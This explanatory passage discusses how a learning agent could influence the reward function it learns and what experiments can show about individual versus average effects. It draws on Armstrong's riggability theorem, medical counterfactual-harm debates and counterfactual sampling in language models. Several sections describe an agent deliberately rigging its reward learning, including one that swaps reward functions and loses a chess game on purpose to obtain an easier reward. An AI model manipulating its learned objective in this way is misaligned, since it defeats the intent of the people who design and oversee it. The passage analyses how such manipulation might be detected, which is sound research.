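In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. In the first of their four studies, with 1,092 people, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. An operator who gave half the users each version would raise average belief by less than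 one point.

The two averages were similar in size, but the distributions differed. Of the people who heard arguments against their theory, 16% moved at least 40 points in the intended direction, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. These changes between two ratings by the same person are not quite individual effects, because some people's ratings would have changed anyway. Costello and colleagues didn't include a group without a persuasive conversation because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no average change in such groups. Even if the average would have barely changed without persuasion, random changes in individual ratings could still make some people look more persuadable than they are.

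They also pooled all four studies, with 3,996 people, and used a *causal forest*, a machine-learning method that searches many personal characteristics for those that predict the size of the effect. The estimated difference between hearing arguments for a theory and against it was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of people and 39.1 in the most movable. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, and frequent users of AI moved less. These estimates are conditional averages, not individual effects. Like the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, these studies measured beliefs, not a learned reward.

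*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) attributes 76% of the variation in its results to real differences between studies, such as which model the researchers used, rather than to chance. This figure could easily be mistaken for evidence about individuals, but it does not measure differences between people.

### Looking for differences between people

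Researchers can look for varying effects by comparing subgroups, as Conlon and Schwardmann did with people's initial leanings. In the tax example, asking users for their opinion beforehand would reveal the reversal, because supporters would move down by 0.2 and opponents up by 0.2. But researchers have to know which characteristic matters and measure it in advance. Mills, Higgins and colleagues (2021) note in *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects* that detecting a difference between subgroups takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

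They also recommend comparing variances, which doesn't require researchers to name a subgroup. A treatment that has the same effect on everyone leaves the spread of outcomes unchanged. In one of their examples, a trial of online therapy for depression, the standard deviation of symptom scores after four months was 11.2 with therapy and 13.5 without. This suggests that therapy helped the most depressed patients most and so brought scores closer together. But the evidence was weak, with 210 patients remaining in the trial and a p-value of about 0.06. Mills and colleagues found that single trials rarely have enough people for this comparison and that researchers do better to combine several.

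A difference in variance can have other causes. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* lists selective dropout and the properties of the measuring scale among them, and recommends treating such differences as screening evidence. In a chatbot trial, dropout would shrink the spread if people with extreme opinions were more likely to abandon a conversation that challenged them.

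The case of equal variances is more contentious. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* argues that a constant effect is then the simple and believable explanation, so the average effect is also each patient's effect. This is a reasonable inference for a graded outcome, since effects that vary between patients would leave the variances equal only through the coincidence in the variance formula. But equal variances don't prove that the effect is constant, and the reversed opinions in the tax example are a counterexample.

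More sensitive tests have the same limitation. *Tuning-Free Tests for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity via Expectile Processes* (2026) compares whole distributions, looking for any difference other than a constant shift. *Testing Treatment Effect Heterogeneity with Functional Outcomes* (2026) compares how much people within each group differ from one another, using outcomes measured over time. According to both papers, people can respond differently without the test detecting it. Neither kind of test would detect the reversed opinions, because the ratings in the two groups have exactly the same distribution.

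For yes-or-no feedback, comparing variances adds nothing to comparing means. If a share p of users gives a thumbs up, the variance is p(1 − p), so equal approval rates imply equal variances. If two versions of a chatbot have the same approval rate, a developer who has only those rates can't tell whether the new version satisfies the same users as the old one or has gained some and lost as many others. Breaking the rates down by users' earlier ratings would reveal some of these changes. Among users who look alike in everything the developer has recorded, experiments can at best place bounds on how many changed their rating.

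## Whether experiments can show that no individual effect exists

When an experiment finds no average effect, either the agent's actions make no difference in any case, or their effects cancel out. Armstrong and colleagues proved that if a learning process is unriggable, an explanation with no individual effects fits the observations perfectly. An explanation with many individual effects usually fits them too, so the observations alone can't establish whether the process is uninfluenceable.

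### The uninfluenceable counterpart

Suppose a learning process ρ is unriggable for a prior ξ. The theorem guarantees that there is another process ρ′, with its own prior ξ′ and possibly different worlds, such that:

- after every history and action, each observation is as likely under ξ′ as under ξ;
- after every complete history, ρ and ρ′ give the same expected reward function;
- ρ′ is uninfluenceable for ξ′.

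A policy's value depends only on how likely it makes each history and on the expected reward function given that history. Every policy therefore has the same value under ρ′ as under ρ, and the agent has no reason to behave differently.

The proof replaces the original worlds with deterministic ones. Each new world is a list of what the agent would see after every possible sequence of actions. The prior ξ′ draws each observation on the list at random using the original probabilities, with a separate draw for each sequence of actions. The correct reward function for a world is the agent's initial expected reward function plus the change that each observation on the list would make to it. This sum includes observations that would follow actions the agent never takes, so it depends only on the world.

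The agent sees only the part of the list that matches its own actions. The rest adds nothing on average, because under an unriggable process the expected change is zero after any action. The expected reward function therefore stays the same.

The child with four equally likely worlds starts from ½R_B + ½R_D. Hearing "banker" from either parent adds ½R_B − ½R_D, and hearing "doctor" subtracts the same amount. In BB both parents would say "banker", so we add the change twice and get 1½R_B − ½R_D. In BD the two changes cancel, which leaves ½R_B + ½R_D.

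| World | Original reward, asking the mother | Original reward, asking the father | Correct function in the counterpart | Reward in the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BB | 10 | 10 | 1½R_B − ½R_D | 14.5 |
| BD | 10 | 1 | ½R_B + ½R_D | 5.5 |
| DB | 1 | 10 | ½R_B + ½R_D | 5.5 |
| DD | 1 | 1 | 1½R_D − ½R_B | −3.5 |

If the mother says "banker", the child could be in BB or BD, and its reward in the counterpart averages (14.5 + 5.5)/2 = 10. If she says "doctor", the average is (5.5 − 3.5)/2 = 1. Both averages match those in the original, as do the averages for the father. But in BD, the choice of parent changes the reward by 9 in the original and has no effect on it in the counterpart.

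The function for BB, which penalizes success as a doctor, is the same odd one that appeared when we made a riggable process unriggable by arithmetic. Armstrong and colleagues point out that 2R_B in BB, 2R_D in DD and a reward of zero in the other two worlds would work equally well. Unusual functions like these are unavoidable if the four worlds stay equally likely, because no ordinary mixture of the two careers, with weights between 0 and 1, gives the right averages.

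### A ghost in the family

Armstrong also describes a counterpart that needs no odd reward functions. A ghost has an opinion about the child's career. Once the child has decided which parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own opinion as the answer. The ghost favours banking in one possible world and medicine in the other. In each world, the child would hear the same answer from either parent.

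If the two worlds are equally likely, each parent says "banker" half the time, just as when the four original worlds are equally likely. We could send a million children to their mothers and a million to their fathers without finding any evidence for or against the ghost. Yet the choice of parent determines the child's career in half of the original families and in none of the haunted ones. So the frequency of individual effects is not *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data don't determine it without further assumptions.

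A similar ghost can explain longer interactions, provided no candidate reward function is a mixture of the others. The ghost picks a reward function R at the start, using the agent's initial probabilities. After history h and action a, it then produces observation o with probability

P(o | h a, ξ) × P(R | h a o) / P(R | h),

where P(R | h) is the probability that the agent, having reached h, expects to end up giving to R. These probabilities add up to 1 because P(R | h) is a martingale. The agent sees each observation as often as before and learns the same reward function from it, but the ghost settled that function before the agent acted.

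In the chess example, this construction settles the agent's reward function in advance, and the agent's decision to make the swap changes how the coin lands. The coin still lands heads half the time with or without the swap, so no series of games would contradict this account. The process now formally counts as uninfluenceable, but the agent still makes the swap and loses on purpose. Equivalence to an uninfluenceable process therefore doesn't prevent the behaviour that made the original process objectionable.

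Most people would reject this account because they believe the swap can't affect the coin. The 2017 definition would also rule it out, since it allowed only redescriptions that agree about what the agent would have seen if it had acted differently. The 2020 theorem requires only that redescriptions give the same probabilities of observations, which are all an experiment can check.

### How often the parents could disagree

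Experiments do limit the possible explanations. Let p be the probability that the mother says "banker" and q the probability that the father does. A trial that assigns children to parents at random can estimate p and q, but not x, the probability that both would say "banker" in the same family, because each child asks only one parent.

The parents disagree in BD, which has probability p − x, and in DB, which has probability q − x. The chance that they disagree is therefore

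p + q − 2x.

The value of x can't exceed p or q. It also can't be below 0 or below p + q − 1, since the probability of DD, 1 − p − q + x, would then be negative. Putting in the largest and smallest possible values of x gives

|p − q| ≤ chance of disagreement ≤ the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q.

If p and q are both ½, the range is from 0 to 1. The ghost example gives 0, four equally likely worlds give ½, and parents who always contradict each other give 1.

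Now suppose the child finds its mother's diary, which describes the family's hopes for the child. After reading the diary, the child gives the mother a 0.9 chance of saying "banker" and the father a 0.3 chance. The probability that the parents disagree must then be between 0.6 and 0.8. Asking the mother instead of the father raises the chance of "banker" by 0.6, so the process is riggable, as it was with the neighbour's remark.

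The diary also rules out the ghost, which would give both parents the same chance of saying "banker". Suppose half of all families have a diary like this one, and in the other half the diary gives the mother a 0.1 chance of saying "banker" and the father a 0.7 chance. Each parent still says "banker" half the time overall. A trial that doesn't record the diaries finds no average effect, and its results are consistent with the parents disagreeing in anywhere from 0% to 100% of families. A trial that records them finds average effects of +0.6 and −0.6 in the two groups, and shows that the parents disagree in 60% to 80% of families.

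If the parents had agreed on a career beforehand, p and q would be equal in every kind of diary. But an experimenter who collects ten kinds and finds p and q equal in all of them has not ruled out that they differ in an eleventh.

### What a trial can prove

Statisticians have derived similar results for medical treatments. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, count a patient as harmed if they die with a treatment but would have lived without it. As in the transplant table, the average effect on deaths is the share of patients harmed minus the share saved, so it can be zero even if the treatment harmed many. Where the true frequency of harm falls within the bounds depends, they write, on a quantity that is "completely uninformed by the observed data".

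Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) give exact conditions for what the data can establish in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, a reply to critics in a dispute over how medicine should define harm. Trial data prove that a treatment harmed somebody only if the average effect is harmful. Influence on a reward function can go in either direction, so trial data prove that somebody's reward function was influenced only if the average effect is not zero. The formula for the parents agrees, since its lower limit, |p − q|, is above zero only when p and q differ. If a trial also records features such as diaries, a nonzero average effect in any one group defined by those features is enough to prove influence.

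The other condition concerns the exact frequency of harm. Trial data determine this frequency only if everyone in one arm has the same outcome. Sarvet and Stensrud quote the statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, who call this "a most unusual state of affairs". The parents' bounds likewise meet only when at least one parent's answer is certain.

| Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Average effect | Chance that they disagree |
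|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 | +0.7 | exactly 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | exactly 0 |

The last row is the kind of case a designer hopes to find, but it isn't very useful. A trial can prove that the choice of parent never matters only if both parents always give the same answer in every family, and a child who knew this would learn nothing by asking.

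The experimenter can get a tighter upper limit on how often the parents disagree by measuring things that the child doesn't know. Suppose the experimenter uses sealed diaries to divide the families into two groups. In one group each parent says "banker" 95% of the time, and in the other each says it 5% of the time. The parents then disagree in at most 10% of families, although a child who hasn't read the diaries still has a lot to learn. The better the experimenter can predict the answers, the lower this limit becomes, but it reaches zero only if the predictions are perfect.

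Observing people's own choices can also help. Sarvet and Stensrud combine trial data with records of patients who chose their own treatment, because a patient's choice can reveal something about how the patient would respond. The same method could detect a child who rigs its learning. Suppose each parent says "banker" half the time in a trial, but when children choose which parent to ask, half choose each parent and 80% of each group hear "banker".

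The mothers of children who would choose their mother therefore say "banker" 80% of the time. The average for all mothers is 50%, so the other mothers must say it 20% of the time. The same reasoning applies to the fathers.

| Children who would choose | Mother says "banker" | Father says "banker" |
|---|---|---|
| the mother | 80% | 20% |
| the father | 20% | 80% |
| All children | 50% | 50% |

The parents disagree in at least 60% of families in each group, whereas the trial alone was compatible with any share from 0% to 100%. This conclusion assumes that the families in the trial resemble the others, and that parents answer the same way whether or not the child chose them. Developers could make the same comparison by letting an agent act freely in some runs and assigning its actions at random in others. If the agent gets the easier reward function more often when it acts freely than it would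 under any assigned action, its choices must affect which reward function it gets in some individual cases. If it doesn't, the agent may have no influence, or it may have influence that it can't predict well enough to use.

### Assumptions that settle the matter

If the father never says "banker" unless the mother would say it too, DB is impossible, and the parents disagree with probability p − q. The assumption that an effect goes in only one direction is called *monotonicity*. It makes individual effects identifiable, but it also rules out cancellation. A designer who makes this assumption and finds a zero average effect can conclude that there is no individual effect, but that conclusion depends mostly on the assumption.

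*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) compares two versions of monotonicity. It studies systems that give a person a short list of possible answers, such as diagnoses, and require the person to choose from it. The list can improve average accuracy and still cause harm, because a person who would have been right alone may be wrong when using it.

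The stronger assumption is that each person who would pick the correct answer from a longer list would also pick it from a shorter list that includes it. Under this assumption, harm occurs exactly when a person would have been right on their own but the correct answer is missing from the list. Nobody can test this assumption, because that would require observing two choices by the same person in the same situation.

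The weaker assumption is that people are, on average, at least as accurate with a shorter list that includes the correct answer. An experiment can test this assumption, but the assumption only gives bounds on how often the list causes harm. For example, suppose that in 5% of cases doctors are right on their own and the list leaves out the correct diagnosis, and in 12% they are wrong on their own and the list includes it. The stronger assumption implies that the list causes harm in exactly 5% of cases, while the weaker one implies only that the figure is between 5% and 17%.

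Someone who knows the mechanism can determine whether an individual effect exists without assuming that effects go in one direction. In another example by Armstrong and colleagues, the parents write down their answers before the child chooses which parent to follow, and the child reads both answers afterwards. A child who follows its mother's "banker" and then reads "doctor" in its father's handwriting knows that its choice determined its career. It has seen both potential outcomes for one family, which an ordinary trial cannot show.

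The theorem still gives an uninfluenceable counterpart by adding twelve impossible worlds, in which choosing a parent changes what the parents have already written. The resulting sixteen worlds each have probability 1/16 and together predict the same observations as the original four, so the child's observations don't rule out the added twelve. We reject them because we know that a later choice doesn't change written answers.

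### Running the same case twice

Experimenters can also see both outcomes when everything happens inside a computer. *The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference*, a blog post for machine-learning researchers, explains that they can run a program, change one action and run it again from the same state with the same random seed, the number that determines the program's sequence of random choices. The difference between the two outcomes is an individual effect. A developer could rerun a simulated family this way to see whether the child's choice of parent matters.

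Rerunning many cases with a different action can come close to showing that no individual effect exists. If a developer does this for 1,000 randomly chosen cases and the learned reward function never changes, the developer can be 95% confident that such changes occur in fewer than about 0.3% of cases. This bound covers only the actions tried and the kinds of case sampled, and an agent that searches for an advantage may find a rare exception.

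People can't be returned to their earlier state for a second trial. If a child asks its mother today and its father tomorrow, the father is answering a child who has already spoken to its mother, and the parents may have talked in the meantime. According to the blog post, treating such a delayed second trial as a rerun requires the strong assumptions that the first treatment no longer has any effect and that everything else that matters is the same as before.

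Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* that even in software, reusing the seed isn't enough to recreate the noise if the change makes a text longer or shorter. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses random numbers to choose each one. If the text before a choice has a different length, the random numbers no longer line up with the same positions. Chatzi and colleagues therefore save the state of the random number generator at every step, so they can recreate the noise for each position.

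In one example, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and ends up alone. The researchers then changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence and had the model write the rest again. With new random numbers for sampling, the story diverged after a few words. With the original ones, it followed Lyra's story for more than two sentences, until Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. Comparing the original story with the version that used new random numbers would mix the effect of the name with the effect of chance.

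### Choosing the noise

Most users of a language model can't save its random numbers. They can estimate how often it gives each answer, but, as in a trial of real parents, those frequencies don't determine what would have happened in an individual run under the other condition. Suppose one model plays both the mother and the father, depending on the prompt. If the mother said "banker" in one run, what the father would have said in that run depends on how the model turns its probabilities into a choice.

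A common method of sampling a token draws one random number between 0 and 1, then adds up the probabilities of the possible tokens in a fixed order and picks the token at which the total reaches that number. The *Gumbel-max* method instead draws a separate noise value for each token, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest sum. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a value no greater than g is exp(−e^(−g)). With this noise, the method picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it.

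The table gives the chance that the two simulated parents disagree under different assumptions about the noise.

| Assumption | Both say "banker" with probability 0.5 | Mother 0.9, father 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Same Gumbel noise for both | 0 | 0.6 |
| Same random number, tokens in the same order | 0 | 0.6 |
| New random number for each parent | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| Same random number, tokens in reverse order for the father | 1 | 0.8 |

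Every row is consistent with everything a user could observe by prompting the model, and the rows include both the lower and upper bounds. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, gives a similar example with two prompts and two answers. In it, the same output probabilities are compatible with a counterfactual answer that is certain to differ from the actual one and with one that is certain to match it.

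Researchers who generate counterfactual text have mostly chosen Gumbel noise, for reasons that have little to do with evidence about individual cases. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that two causal models can predict the same results for every intervention but different counterfactuals. They justify their choice mainly by pointing out that psychologists and economists have long used similar models of how people choose. *TACC* (2026), a paper on causal models with discrete outcomes, uses Gumbel noise because it gives an exact formula for inferring the noise from an observed outcome.

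Chatzi and colleagues chose this method because it keeps the counterfactual text close to the original. If a change to the prompt makes the original token more likely relative to every alternative, the model will still choose that token. For example, if a model picked A when A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.4, it will also pick A when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) adds that the method always makes the observed token more likely in the counterfactual text.

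With two possible answers, shared Gumbel noise always gives the lowest chance of disagreement that the data allow, |p − q|. A tester who assumes shared Gumbel noise will therefore find no individual effect whenever the average effect is zero. Unless the model really does sample this way, that finding would come from the assumption.

Chatzi and colleagues measured how much the sampling method matters for longer texts. They took a model's answers to 2,000 questions, changed one token at two different places in each, and had the model rewrite everything after the change. Reusing the noise from the original answer kept the new text closer to that answer than drawing new noise did. The text stayed closer with Gumbel noise than with the method that uses a single random number, although both methods give the same token probabilities. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses this flexibility by treating the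 recovered noise as an adjustable control on how closely a rewritten text resembles the original.

The choice also affects tests for bias. In another experiment, Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct invent census records and kept the 114 people who had an income. The men and women had the same median income. But when the researchers changed a person's sex and reused the noise, most of the men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most of the women's stayed the same or rose. The researchers could have estimated the average effect of the change with new noise, but the number of people whose income changes depends on the noise model.

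Beckers argues that we should usually treat a language model's choices as truly random. We can then find out what it would have answered to a different prompt by running that prompt, and the original answer provides no information about the result. On this view, the simulated parents have a one in two chance of disagreeing when each says "banker" half the time. Inferring the Gumbel noise from the original choice can give different probabilities, even when the new prompt makes that choice impossible. Beckers cites a case in which a model chose the second of three options. Running a new prompt would give the options probabilities of 0.4, 0 and 0.6, but inferring the noise from the original choice changes them to 0.35, 0 and 0.65.

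In practice, computers use deterministic random number generators, so there is a definite answer to what a particular program would have done. Beckers objects that this answer may depend on irrelevant details. For example, if the program takes its seed from the clock, the father might reply differently on Wednesday than he would have on Tuesday. A developer can avoid this by saving the noise and using it for both parents. If each says "banker" half the time, they will then always agree, because the saved noise does what the ghost did in Armstrong's story.

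## Whether the definition needs counterfactuals

The individual criterion compares the reward function an agent learned with the one it would have learned in the same case if it had acted differently. Some statisticians think such comparisons have no place in decisions, because no one can observe both results in the same case. They have mostly made this argument about medical harm. Much of that dispute also applies to influence on a reward function, because a treatment that kills as many patients as it saves has the same structure as a choice of parent that creates as many bankers as it prevents.

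### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

The clearest case for counterfactuals is an example in *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022). Half of the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The recovery rate is therefore 80% with either treatment.

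The treatments differ in how their outcomes compare with what would have happened to the same patients without treatment. Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway. Half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it, so 10% of all patients die because of treatment 2 when they would otherwise have lived.

| | Recover | Would have died untreated, but live | Would have lived untreated, but die |
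|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

Both treatments raise the recovery rate by 30 percentage points, but Richens and colleagues argue that doctors would still choose treatment 1. To give an AI system the same preference, they define the *counterfactual harm* of an action in each case as how much better off the person would have been under a default action, here no treatment, or zero if the default would have been no better. The system maximises the person's expected utility minus λ times the expected harm, which is the average harm over all cases. The designers choose λ, a positive number. If recovery is worth 1 and death 0, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ.

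Avoiding harm in this sense is different from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice has an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return $80, or make a clever trade that adds $10 whatever the market does. An assistant that subtracts a penalty for variance never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty, and with a large enough penalty it cancels the investment. A harm-averse assistant never reduces Alice's expected return. It isn't penalized for losses the market would have caused anyway, and the trade leaves her better off in every case.

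### Objectives that look only at outcomes

Adjusting the reward can produce the same behaviour without counterfactuals, but this can fail if the drugs change. If designers deduct extra points for deaths after treatment 2, for example, the agent will choose treatment 1. Suppose the manufacturers then change both drugs, so that treatment 1 cures 80% of patients and kills 20%, while treatment 2 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Both treatments still have an 80% recovery rate, so an agent retrained on the new outcomes continues to choose treatment 1, and 10% of patients now die who would have lived without treatment.

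Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call an action *strictly harmful* if another action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. They show that, for any objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, the environment could change so that a policy maximising the objective takes strictly harmful actions. Their own harm-averse objective does not lead to such actions in any environment.

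The theorem assumes that no hidden factor affects both the agent's action and the outcome, and that there are at least two actions besides the default. It also assumes that the person cares enough about outcomes that, for any two of these three actions, the best outcome of one is better than the worst outcome of the other. This excludes a patient who would rather die treated than live untreated. These assumptions are mild, but the theorem shows only that some harmful change is possible, not that one is likely. It also keeps the objective fixed while the environment changes, whereas designers who heard about the new drugs could move the extra deduction to treatment 1.

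The harm-averse objective also needs information that outcomes don't contain. A trial with 80% recovery with a treatment and 50% without it is compatible with any rate of harm from 0% to 20%. We know the true rates for the two treatments only because the example specifies how each one works. An agent with an outdated model of the drugs would make the same mistake as the agent that looks only at outcomes.

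### Deciding without counterfactuals

Philip Dawid, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, has argued since 2000 that causal inference can do without potential outcomes. Giving each patient a pair of outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, assumes that something about the patient already determines both. Dawid thinks this makes sense only if the universe is fully deterministic. Even then, nobody has the information to predict both outcomes, so we must base decisions on probabilities given what we know.

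Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, recommend giving each patient whichever treatment has the higher recovery rate among patients with the same known characteristics. No other rule that uses the same information leads to more recoveries. Whenever a rule based on counterfactual harm leads to a different treatment, fewer patients recover, so Dawid and Senn call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided".

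This is a serious objection to accepting fewer recoveries in exchange for less harm. It doesn't apply to the choice between treatments 1 and 2, because the harmless one has the same recovery rate as the other.

Sarvet and Stensrud add that patients almost never find out whether a treatment harmed them in the counterfactual sense, so nobody can check directly whether a policy of minimising such harm has worked. They also doubt that the counterfactual definition matches what doctors mean by "do no harm". A doctor who prescribes a new drug that is as good on average as the old one follows accepted standards of care, even if the new drug kills some patients whom the old one would have saved. They instead define *interventionist harm* as giving a patient a treatment with a lower expected utility than the alternative, given the patient's relevant characteristics.

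### Mueller and Pearl's example

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl replied with an example of a harmful treatment that, they argued, only a counterfactual analysis would detect. In a randomised trial of a drug for a deadly disease, 49% of men survive with the drug and 21% without it, and the figures for women are the same. Outside the trial, patients choose for themselves, and 70% of each sex take the drug. Among men, 70% of those who take it survive, as do 70% of those who decline it. By combining the two sets of data, Mueller and Pearl calculated that the drug kills no women but kills 21% of all men, who would have lived without it.

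The calculation works like the earlier one for children who choose which parent to ask. Men who choose the drug and survive make up 49% of all men (70% of 70%). Among men given the drug at random in the trial, the survival rate is also 49%. Those who would have chosen the drug account for all of these survivors, so the men who would have declined it must all die when they get it. By the same reasoning, the men who would have chosen the drug must all die without it.

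| Men who would | Share of men | Survive with the drug | Survive without it | Effect on survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| choose the drug | 70% | 70% | 0% | +70 points |
| decline it | 30% | 0% | 70% | −70 points |
| All men | 100% | 49% | 21% | +28 points |

The drug kills 70% of the men who would decline it, which is 21% of all men. But the last column contains only average effects, and Sarvet and Stensrud use these to show that the counterfactual analysis was unnecessary. The drug lowers the risk of death by 0.28 among all men but raises it by 0.70 among those who would decline it. An analyst who treats a patient's intention as a characteristic, like age, therefore detects the harm and learns which men to leave untreated. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the two kinds of analysis always agree on whether such data establish harm.

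The grouped analysis also leads to a better decision. If doctors follow each man's intention, 70% of men survive. Dawid and Senn consider a doctor who doesn't know the intentions and weighs harm three times as heavily as benefit. The drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%, so this doctor withholds it, because 49 is less than 3 × 21. Only 21% of men then survive, compared with 49% if all of them had been given the drug.

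Real data would rarely be so clear. These men avoid whichever option is certain to kill them, as if they could foresee it. The calculation also requires patients in the trial to resemble those outside it, which Dawid and Senn consider highly implausible. They cite a large arthritis trial with two nearly identical parts, in which patients on the same drug had different results in each part.

Sarvet and Stensrud's theorem covers harm that can be proved from data. Treatment 2 in the example by Richens and colleagues raises the recovery rate, so neither kind of analysis would detect harm in data from a trial of it. The remaining disagreement is over whether to act on knowledge of how a treatment works when outcomes alone can't confirm that knowledge.

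### A ranking that runs in a circle

Comparing three or more treatments by how many patients each one harms can give inconsistent advice. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives a hypothetical example with three ways to manage latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill, and ranks the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
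|---|---|---|
| No treatment | death (1), 1/6 of patients | latent tuberculosis (4), 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 | cure with side effects (5), 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 5/6 | cure without side effects (6), 1/6 |

Trials of these treatments would only give bounds on how many patients do better on one than on another, because they would not show how the same patient would do under each. Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, and worse for the rest. Weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3. But leaving patients untreated is better than giving them weak antibiotics for between 2/3 and 5/6. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then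 to weak antibiotics, and then back to no treatment.

The circle arises because the doctor counts patients without considering how much each one gains or loses, so avoiding death counts the same as avoiding some nausea. If we use the ranks from 1 to 6 as utilities, all three options have the same average, 3.5. Other utilities can put the options in any order, but they can't produce a circle, because each option still has a single average. Sawant and Stensrud conclude that counterfactual harm is a poor basis for decisions when outcomes are more varied than life and death.

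That conclusion is too broad. Richens and colleagues' measure accounts for the size of each loss and compares every action with the same default. Each action therefore gets one score, so the ranking can't be circular. Sawant and Stensrud's doctor instead changes the standard of comparison at every step.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, give a more general reply. If we care about what the alternative would have done, taking strong antibiotics instead of nothing is a different option from taking them instead of weak antibiotics, even though the patient swallows the same pills. Preferences over options described in this fuller way can satisfy all the standard axioms of expected utility, including the one that rules out circular preferences. The drawback is that the ranking of two treatments may depend on which other treatments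 exist.

Koch and colleagues also state when pairwise comparisons are sure to avoid circles, however the outcomes pair up. The utility of choosing one option over another must have the form

u(y) + h(y, y′),

where y is the outcome of the chosen option, y′ is the outcome of the other, and h stays the same if we swap y and y′. The second term is then the same whichever option we choose, so the decision depends only on u, the utility of the actual outcome. A guarantee against circles in pairwise comparisons therefore removes the counterfactual part from the decision.

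### From harm to influence

Harm has a direction and a size, whereas the individual criterion asks only whether two actions ever lead to different reward functions in the same world. Let D(a, b) be the probability that actions a and b do so. For any three actions,

D(a, c) ≤ D(a, b) + D(b, c).

D satisfies the triangle inequality because, in any world where a and c lead to different functions, b must lead to a different function from at least one of them. If D(a, b) and D(b, c) are both zero, D(a, c) is therefore zero too. This makes "no influence" transitive, so Sawant and Stensrud's objection does not affect the criterion itself.

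Small differences can add up when the test is for "almost no influence" rather than none. If a tester allows a difference of 1% between each action and the next in a list, the first and the eleventh could differ by 10%. Comparing every action with one default is safer, because if each differs from the default by at most 1%, no two actions can differ by more than 2%.

The comparisons become circular again if the tester asks which action manipulates more. Suppose that the child can also ask its grandmother, that law is a third career, worth 5, and that the three worlds below are equally likely.

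| World | Mother's answer | Father's answer | Grandmother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | banker, 10 | lawyer, 5 | doctor, 1 |
| 2 | doctor, 1 | banker, 10 | lawyer, 5 |
| 3 | lawyer, 5 | doctor, 1 | banker, 10 |

The mother names an easier career than the father in two worlds out of three. The father names an easier one than the grandmother equally often, and so does the grandmother compared with the mother. A tester who ranks the three questions by how often each yields the easier reward therefore gets a cycle. The child is indifferent between the questions, because it expects 16/3 from each. Each relative names each career with probability 1/3, so the average effect of changing the relative is zero, even though every such change alters the career in every world. With only two careers, as with life and death, this cycle can't occur, because the relative who more often gives the easier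 answer is the one more likely to say "banker".

Dawid and Senn's best argument is harder to apply to agents that learn their reward function. In medicine, both sides agree on what counts as a recovery, so they can count recoveries under each rule. Such an agent changes the standard it uses to judge its own success, so anyone who argues that the average criterion produces more reward has to specify whose reward function measures that reward.

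Sarvet and Stensrud's remedy transfers to the chess example, with the coin corresponding to the men's intentions. Suppose somebody tosses the coin in advance and keeps it covered until after the agent decides whether to swap the reward functions. An experimenter who can see the coin finds opposite average effects after heads and after tails, and so detects the manipulation without counterfactuals.

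Counterfactuals are still necessary when no recorded characteristic distinguishes the cases, as in the ghost example, where ordinary and haunted families look the same to any experimenter. By Wu and Wang's test, the individual criterion is therefore counterfactual. Its formal definition refers only to a prior over possible worlds, but that prior includes how the parents' answers pair up. The average criterion, unriggability, is interventional because it needs only the probability of each observation after each action.

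The theorem about harmful objectives has a counterpart for manipulation penalties. A penalty that depends only on the agent's history treats ordinary and haunted families alike. Designers who want to penalise influence only in ordinary families have to supply a model of how the parents come to their answers.

### Answers that nobody has settled yet

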